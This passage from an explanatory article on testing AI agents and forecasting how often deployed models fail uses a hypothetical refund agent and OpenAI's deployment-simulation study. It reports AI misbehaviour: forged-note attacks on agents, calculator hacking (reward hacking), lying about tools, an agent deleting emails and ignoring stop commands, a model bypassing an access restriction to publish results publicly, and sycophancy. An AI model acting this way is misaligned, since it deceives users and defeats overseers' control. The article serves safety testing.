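The drop from eight to seven could easily be chance, but the drop from seven to zero is very unlikely to be. The filters appear to stop this attack, but the model underneath is still vulnerable to it. If the tester had restored everything at once, they would have seen only the zero and dropped the candidate. Instead, they can try notes that might get past the filters, and warn the shop that replacing the filters could expose the problem. Real systems often have protections that a test lacks. *T-MAP* mentions permission checks and requests for the user's confirmation, and warns that its success rates may not carry over to real deployments because of them.

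The last step is to try the real system under supervision, with the shop's permission. The tester uses a test account and orders placed for the purpose, and a staff member approves each payment before any money moves. If the agent tries to pay the $400, that counts as a failure even if the staff member blocks it. The chats should be labeled in the shop's records so nobody mistakes them for real complaints.

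The shop may not allow enough supervised tests for all 60 candidates. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which tests to run on robots and self-driving cars. After each batch of real tests, the method corrects its predictions about which scenarios will fail, and it favours kinds of scenario it hasn't yet covered. It found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other methods with the same number of tests, though in two of the four tasks the "real" system was itself a simulation. A refund tester can do something similar by hand. They could start with two or three candidates of each kind, and if the forged notes work on the real agent but the angry customers don't, spend most of the remaining tests on forged notes. They should keep a few tests for scenarios the stand-in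 passed.

If the supervised tests produce more transcripts than people can read, a second model can help decide which to read first. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) ranked an agent's runs by another model's estimate of how likely each was to be correct. On AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps, this ranking put a failed run below a successful one 89% of the time, while ranking by the agent's own confidence did so 79% of the time. On two other tests, the advantage was only three or four percentage points.

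If a candidate never makes the real agent fail, the tester should record it as unconfirmed, along with the number of runs and the version of the agent. The candidate is worth trying again whenever the shop changes the model, the system prompt or the filters.

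## Forecasting how often the deployed system will fail

After confirming that a forged note fools the refund agent, the shop still doesn't know whether this will happen twice a year or twice a day. That depends partly on how often customers send forged notes, which can't be estimated from scenarios chosen to cause trouble. Deployment simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026, draws situations from real conversations instead. OpenAI then compared the forecasts with what the released models did with real users, which is a much more direct check than comparing one artificial test with another.

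### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the shop wants to give its refund agent a new model and has kept last month's chats. It would go through six steps:

1. Pick customer messages at random from recent chats, and keep each chat up to and including that message. The part it keeps is called the prefix. The old agent's reply and everything after it are thrown away.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in surroundings as close as possible to the live ones.
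3. Have an automated auditor read the replies for kinds of failure that aren't yet on the shop's list, and add any that matter.
4. Write grading instructions for each failure, for a model that will label the replies, and then stop changing them.
5. Run the graders and turn the counts into forecasts. If 7 of 20,000 replies claim a refund that the agent never issued, the forecast is 35 per 100,000.
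6. After release, run the same graders on the new agent's real replies and compare.

Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader after release would find more failures even if the agent behaved exactly as forecast.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve results in early experiments. It might still help with a refund agent that gives in only after a long argument. Some prefixes will contain such an argument, but the customer will have been arguing with the old agent rather than the one being tested.

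### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the forecasts cover the three later releases, with 20 kinds of failure for each.

Eleven of the categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. A refund agent that claims to have issued a refund when it hasn't would be "misrepresenting work completion". GPT-5.4 misrepresented work completion in 259 of every 100,000 real replies, compared with a forecast of 281.

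Williams and colleagues left out chats with file attachments, business accounts, API use, coding agents and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results apply to ordinary text chats. The results also count only the failures that the graders detect. If a grader misses half of all invented tool results, it will miss them both before and after release, and the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high.

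The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. They worked out how test scores had related to real failure rates for the three earlier models, then applied that relationship to GPT-5.4's scores to get a forecast. They could do this for only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

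The other was to assume that the new model would fail exactly as often as the last one had. This was the harder of the two to beat, even though it sounds crude.

### Whether a failure will become more or less common

A shop deciding whether to switch models may mainly want to know which failures will get worse. Testing the nine categories with difficult prompts on each of the three new releases gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

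For example, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from about 18 to 39, so the simulation got the direction right but underestimated the size of the increase. It got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

Extremism accounts for much of the gap between 12 and 7. Without it, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. None of the models tested gave a bad reply to any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counts as wrong. These misses are still a fair criticism of the test, because a test that never produces a failure is a poor forecasting tool.

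Only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers made forecasts before seeing the results. Forecasts from the simulation were right for all four, and those from the difficult prompts were right for two. The other nine changes were tested retrospectively, and it is easier to develop a method that gives the right answers when the results are already known.

Neither method was much use for smaller changes. The simulation was right in 8 of the other 14 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 9, about the same as chance. This is a minor weakness, since few decisions depend on whether harassment goes from 56 to 63 per 100,000.

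Counting all 20 categories, including the dishonest behaviours that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

### How close the forecast rates were

Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. Some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

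The typical error has the same problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×, but for GPT-5.4, simply assuming the rate would stay the same as last time also gave a median error of about 1.5×.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't.

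| Failure | Last release | Forecast | Observed | Error of forecast | Error of last rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
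| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |

The method did best at forecasting how often the system would lie about tools. The simulation predicted that the rate would triple, and it did. A company relying on the previous rate would not have expected the increase.

Williams and colleagues committed in advance to a formal test of the simulation against last time's rate. The test scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures the graders later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three). Its large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts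 for most of the remaining deficit.

They explain this by noting that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the GPT-5.2 rate hard to improve on as a forecast, and that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when real rates are stable. The simulation was closer than the GPT-5.2 rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

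The 8 out of 11 result makes the forecast look better than it is. It counts only categories where the rate changed a lot, and last time's rate was bound to be badly wrong in those. Before release, nobody knows which categories those are. A tester sees only the forecast, so it's more useful to check the categories where the forecast predicted a large change. It differed from last time's rate by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories. The forecast was closer to the true rate in four of them, and last time's rate was closer in the other four.

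There may be a way to get more out of the method. A bias that affects every simulation will largely cancel out if the tester simulates both the old and the new model and uses only the ratio:

forecast = last real rate × (simulated rate of new model ÷ simulated rate of old model)

For harassment, this gives 56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6) = 54.4, which cuts the error from 1.7× to 1.2×. Across the nine categories with published figures for both simulations, it reduces the median error from about 1.5× to about 1.25×. But it improves the forecast in four categories and worsens it in four, so it is only a promising idea.

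### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules on March 6, 2026. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, although OpenAI's system card for the model is dated March 5. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the real results on April 21.

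The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model. After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. They had calculated the difficult-prompt forecasts wrongly, and they had copied GPT-5.2's real rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

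| Version | Beat last time's rate in | p | Beat difficult prompts in | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, original forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after the change to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The win over the difficult prompts went from very convincing to borderline. Williams and colleagues don't count the final figure as confirmation of their hypothesis, even though p is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The first row matters most to a company deciding on a release, and its forecasts didn't clearly beat either alternative.

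Anyone can see this because the researchers published all three versions. They deserve credit for that, especially since one of the corrections weakened their main result. The July version of Williams and colleagues' paper fixes some wording but reports the same figures.

### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error concerns calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Suppose a user asks what 17% of $2,340 is. The model types the calculation into the browser tool, gets $397.80, and presents the answer as something it looked up. The answer is correct, but the user now believes that a source supports it.

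OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model has learned a way to earn credit in training without doing what the training was supposed to encourage. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 and the graders later counted 35.2:

35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21×

In a million replies, that is 352 cases, compared with the 17 forecast. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, suggesting that the problem had almost disappeared when it had tripled. Someone who had ignored the simulation and assumed the previous rate would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

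Sampling error can't explain a miss this large. GPT-5.2's deployment supplied about 200,000 conversations. If the forecast used all of them, 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases, while a faithful simulation would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at discovering new failures. The researchers' automated auditor found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before real users encountered it. The GPT-5 conversations that supplied the prefixes contained no calculator hacking to copy, so the behaviour came from the new model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

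That is one success, in hindsight, and the failure was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 real conversations, so the researchers infer that any new kind occurs at most about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A failure at that rate would be expected about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But this inference relies on the auditor never overlooking a new failure that occurs ten or more times.

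An auditor can apparently detect that something is wrong but underrate how serious it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's monitor for coding agents. OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to test whether it would still detect examples of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half as serious, and human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious.

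### Separating two sources of error

A replay can give a wrong forecast because its environment differs from the live product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running the simulation again after GPT-5.4's release, using prefixes from that model's own conversations.

Here is how that would work for the shop, with invented rates of false refund claims per 100,000 replies:

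| What the shop measures | Rate |
|---|---|
| New agent, simulated on the old agent's chats (the original forecast) | 8 |
| New agent, simulated on its own chats | 10 |
| New agent in real use | 40 |

The first two rows have the same model and simulated surroundings, so the difference between them, the prefix error, comes from the conversations. It is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25×. The last two rows have the same model and kind of conversation, so the difference between them, the environment error, comes from the surroundings. It is 40 ÷ 10 = 4×. The two multiply to give the full error, 40 ÷ 8 = 5×. Because the environment error is larger, the shop should work on its simulated payment tool before collecting newer chats.

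The errors can also partly cancel. If the old chats had given a forecast of 20, the full error would have been only 2×, even though the environment was still off by a factor of four. The shop would have got a decent forecast by luck, and might not get one next time.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21×, so the environment must have accounted for at least a factor of eight.

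The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. That would explain why calculator hacking was affected most, because a model can misuse a browser tool only if the simulation offers it the tool in the usual way. Replays without simulated tools probably also contained fewer tool errors and unexpectedly changed files than real use. These surprises tend to make models mention that they might be in a test, and according to a reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post, that is why such remarks were rarer in those replays.

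OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. That seems right, and later work on simulating tools for coding agents supports it. But the small prefix error was measured on releases a few months apart, in the same product, with broadly similar abilities. Williams and colleagues warn that it is weak evidence about a model that can do something quite new. If the shop's new agent could also cancel subscriptions, for example, last month's chats would contain hardly any requests to do so.

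In the meantime, it should help the shop to replay chats from the past two weeks rather than the past year, as long as two weeks provide enough chats. When the researchers tracked failure rates week by week, the rates typically varied more within one release than they changed from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt during a release may explain some of that variation.

The shop's bigger problem is likely to be sample size. Seven false claims in 20,000 replies give a forecast of 35 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 72. To narrow that range to a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, the shop needs roughly 25 false claims, or about 70,000 replies at this rate. OpenAI has enough ChatGPT traffic to avoid this problem for common failures, but it says it can't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

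A company can also check its environment before releasing a new model. It only has to simulate the current model on that model's own chats and compare the simulated failure rates with the real ones, which it already has. If the simulation can't reproduce the current model's failures, there is little reason to trust its predictions for the next one.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside testers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams's team took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each.

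The average error with WildChat was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. The predictions are still too imprecise to separate two similar models, but an outside tester usually has no real failure rates, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three is useful.

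Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared predicted failure rates with real ones across five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Testing GPT-5.1 on WildChat messages reproduced its calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, though people had written those messages long before any model showed this behavior.

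An outside tester also can't read the model's private reasoning, which the graders normally use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, withholding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for dishonest behaviours from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error barely rose for most categories, but it roughly tripled for hiding uncertainty.

The largest errors came from failures connected with agent-like work, such as lying about tools, claiming unfinished work was done and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error for dishonest behaviours as a whole was much smaller. Still, these are the failures that matter in a refund agent. WildChat contains little that resembles them,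 because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

An outsider's predictions would probably also have larger errors than the published ones. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the full set of safeguards used in ChatGPT, while an outsider would normally call the API, which can behave quite differently. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the predictions against ChatGPT's real failure rates. WildChat's conversations were with older OpenAI models, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

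Anyone can use public conversations to put the same ordinary questions to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to classify which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, an auditing tool that invents high-pressure scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking agreed with that one on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

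Sheahan and Carroll consider two explanations for this. Ordinary chats may reveal how models behave under pressure. The more cautious explanation is that both rankings mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or going along with bad requests, in which case neither is much evidence about rare and serious failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

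### What happened to later forecasts

Forecasts need to be checked against what happens after release, and the results for OpenAI's are mixed so far. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at the model's release, predicted that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the forecast ignored the product's other safeguards. The study later measured 63.4 per 100,000. Changes in measurement make this comparison rough, but the published forecast was closer than the improved April forecast of 36.5.

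In April, the system card for GPT-5.5 forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and said some estimates had significant biases. Nobody has been able to score those forecasts fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that the simulation had changed so much since then that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the predictions.

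The harassment figures show how large such a change can be. The forecast in the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was about 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the forecast in GPT-5.5's card. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new version of the method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the drop must therefore come from the way OpenAI measured it, which is why step four is to keep the graders fixed. If the shop has to change them, it should regrade a sample of the old replies.

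The new version seems to reproduce real use more faithfully. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be. These figures measure only the environment error, and a real forecast would add the prefix error. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking in the simulation, which is encouraging, but the same method had also forecast almost none for GPT-5.4.

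Another successful forecast came from coding agents inside OpenAI, where a simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. When OpenAI monitored the model's real internal use, it found increases of similar size. In September, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

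All of these checks come from the company that developed the method. Other groups can't repeat the main comparison without its private logs, though other AI companies could run the same test on their own. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% success rates for predicting large changes, but omits the forecast that was off by a factor of 21 and the method's failure to predict better than the previous rate did. For a team that already counts its agent's failures, the simplest safeguard is to record last month's rate next to every forecast and track which is closer to the actual rate.

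## Failures that stand-ins miss

A team can track forecasts only for failures that somebody has counted. Other failures may go uncounted because the stand-in never produces them, or because it produces them and nobody notices. Running the same test more times helps with only some of these, so the tester needs to know why the test misses each kind.

### Failures too rare for the sample

Williams and colleagues' once-in-10-million catastrophe shows how easily a large simulation can miss a rare failure. Each conversation avoids it with probability 0.9999999, so the probability that a million independent conversations all avoid it is:

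0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

If a catastrophe occurs in one of every 10 million conversations on average, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of containing one. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations. A product with a billion conversations a year would have about 100 such catastrophes annually.

The same arithmetic gives the 3/*n* rule used earlier. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to one in twenty:

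(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3 per 100,000.

But the derivation bounds only *p*, the stand-in's failure rate. If the shop's stand-in understates some failure 21-fold, as OpenAI's simulation did with calculator hacking, 100,000 clean trials are compatible with up to 3 × 21 = 63 failures per 100,000 real chats. A shop with a million refund chats a year could then have up to 630 failures instead of 30. The tester can't know the right multiplier, because a failure that never occurred in the stand-in leaves nothing to compare with the real rate.

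The bound is often too low even for the stand-in itself. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6 per 100,000. Suppose also that the 100,000 trials are 5,000 scenarios run 20 times each, and the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given scenario. The tester then has closer to 5,000 independent trials, which alone would raise the bound to about 60 per 100,000.

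Other industries set reliability targets that are impractical to confirm by testing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that would take three billion test flight hours without a catastrophic error. Aviation and nuclear engineers also model possible failures explicitly, and often design systems to switch to a safe mode when they are too uncertain. The shop could do something similar by having its payment software reject any refund over $100 that lacks a manager's login, even if someone has persuaded the agent to issue it.

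For finding rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means deliberately including too many risky situations and then correcting for it. Suppose one chat in 10,000 contains a forged manager's note, and the agent overpays in 2% of those. A random sample of 100,000 chats would contain about ten forged notes and have only an 18% chance of showing an overpayment. If the tester instead runs 2,000 chats with forged notes, about 40 will end in overpayment. Multiplying that 2% by the share of real chats with forged notes gives the overall rate:

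0.02 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 per 100,000

This takes a fiftieth as many chats and gives a much better estimate, as long as the invented notes are about as convincing as real ones and the shop knows how often customers send such notes. It can't find a failure in a kind of chat that nobody thought to include.

### Failures that build up

Some failures are common but take time to develop, so a test that stops after one reply won't produce them. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automatic classifier marked every reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of replies marked safe.

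| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Someone who tested only the first reply would have judged four of these six combinations perfectly safe. About 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a tester who can't run 51 exchanges would still learn a lot from six.

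Salmani and Lewis also classified the simulated user's messages, to check whether the replies got worse because the user became more manipulative. The messages generally became safer as the conversations went on, while the replies kept getting worse. That fits the idea that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further concessions more likely. It's not conclusive, because a message such as "What comes next?" looks safe but still continues the original request. The experiment also used only two requests, fairly small models and one classifier that no person checked, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about commercial products.

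The general problem does affect commercial products, however. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports rapid and reproducible safety failures in several leading models that had seemed robust when tested on isolated messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It gives the example that ChatGPT may correctly point a user to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

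Danger can also build up across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show signs of harmful intent in one chat and ask a seemingly harmless question in another. A test that starts each chat from scratch can't reproduce this pattern. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI gives only the improvements, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

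The amount of material an agent handles can cause it to fail even if nobody pressures it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing without approval. It started deleting emails and didn't stop when Yue told it to. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. According to Fortune (2026), Yue had been trying the agent safely in a test inbox for weeks.

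In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue says the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction". In compaction, an agent's software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the session fits within the amount of text the model can handle. Yue says the instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction. This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages telling it to stop.

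The test inbox seems to have been a good stand-in except for its size. If Yue's diagnosis is right, another month of testing there would not have exposed the failure, because the inbox would still have been too small to trigger compaction. The tester needs to fill the session until compaction happens and then check whether the agent still follows its original instructions. For the refund agent, the test could have a customer paste in two years of order history before asking for a $400 refund.

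Customers also learn from what the agent does, which replayed chats can't show. Suppose one customer discovers that mentioning a certain court case gets any refund approved, and posts this online. A trick that appeared in one chat in 100,000 last month could appear in one in 100 this month. A failure rate estimated from the old chats would then be too low, even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop could pay a group of people to request refunds over several days and let them share what worked. After release, it can also look for unusual phrases that suddenly appear in many customers' messages.

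### Abilities that old conversations never exercised

Replayed conversations are unlikely to reveal failures caused by a new tool. In the earlier example, a refund agent gains the ability to cancel subscriptions. Few old chats mention cancelling, and those that do may include a reply saying that the agent can't do it. That reply is then part of the conversation the new agent continues.

Suppose the shop replays 100,000 old chats and the new agent uses its cancellation tool in 20 of them, without making a mistake. The large sample is reassuring about refunds, but the tester has only 20 trials of the cancellation tool, and the agent could still get up to 14% of cancellations wrong. Stratified sampling can't fix this if the old chats contain few suitable requests. Replays can reveal a new habit when ordinary questions trigger it, as happened with calculator hacking, but the tester can't rely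 on that.

A model can also gain an ability without getting a new tool. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem unaided for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. In one case, users had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. It got around a restriction on outside access and also published them on the public site GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions called for that. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

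Those earlier models would have passed a test of whether the results stayed private, but perhaps only because they couldn't get past the restriction. A tester who relies on the old result for a more persistent model assumes that the restriction will still hold. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a series of steps could produce an outcome no user would have approved even though each step looked acceptable. A test that is too short, or a grader that judges one action at a time, will miss these problems.

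OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were minor. This is decent evidence that the fixes work on problems OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence that they will work on whatever the next model learns to do.

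OpenAI concludes that developers should combine testing with a limited release that they monitor and can stop. The shop could first write tests for the cancellation tool, including ones that combine it with refunds. For example, a customer might cancel a yearly subscription, get the money back and then ask for a refund on the same payment. The shop could then let the agent handle a few real cancellations a day, with a staff member approving each one. After 300 without a mistake, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%.

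### Changes outside the model

A company can thoroughly test the right model and then change the system around it. On July 7, 2025, xAI updated code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

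xAI's investigation traced this behaviour to the code and not to the underlying model. The update had accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to follow. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI identified the lines that did the damage. They told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct". When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok joined in.

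None of those lines is a request for extremism, so a reader might have seen nothing wrong with them. A test using polite posts might also have missed the problem. xAI says it normally tests both the model and the complete chatbot before releasing changes. Those tests could have been accurate about the chatbot xAI meant to run, while users were talking to one with different instructions.

This explanation comes from the company, and it doesn't rule out a fault in the model. A model more resistant to hateful content might have ignored the discarded instructions. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is at least partly a fault in the model. Still, xAI reported no problems with its other services that used Grok models, so testing through the API would probably have missed this failure.

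In 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, a coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three separate changes to the product. The API was unaffected. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

| Change | In effect | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|
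| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, but much faster replies |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing wrong |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Nothing wrong in several weeks of tests; a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

These changes made the agent less useful rather than dangerous, but the bug in the second row could easily cause harm in another setting. Suppose the refund agent rejects a claim because the serial number in the customer's photo is wrong, and the customer returns two hours later with an angry message. If the agent has lost its reasoning, it may no longer have a record of why it rejected the claim. Simulated customers usually answer within seconds, so an ordinary test would never trigger the bug, however many chats it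 contained. The tester would have to leave some sessions idle and then resume them.

Two unrelated changes at Anthropic, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company, also made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public. It will also run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt and introduce riskier changes gradually.

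The shop can take similar precautions. Its software could save the complete text that the model receives in a sample of live chats and compare the standing instructions in it with the approved version. That would reveal an accidental addition like Grok's before the agent said anything offensive. The shop could also use test accounts to send the live agent a small, fixed set of chats every hour. Some should be hostile, since polite ones might not have exposed Grok's problem.

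### Failures nobody was measuring

Even a perfect stand-in won't predict a failure that nobody checks for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

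According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests of a model update had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of real users and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

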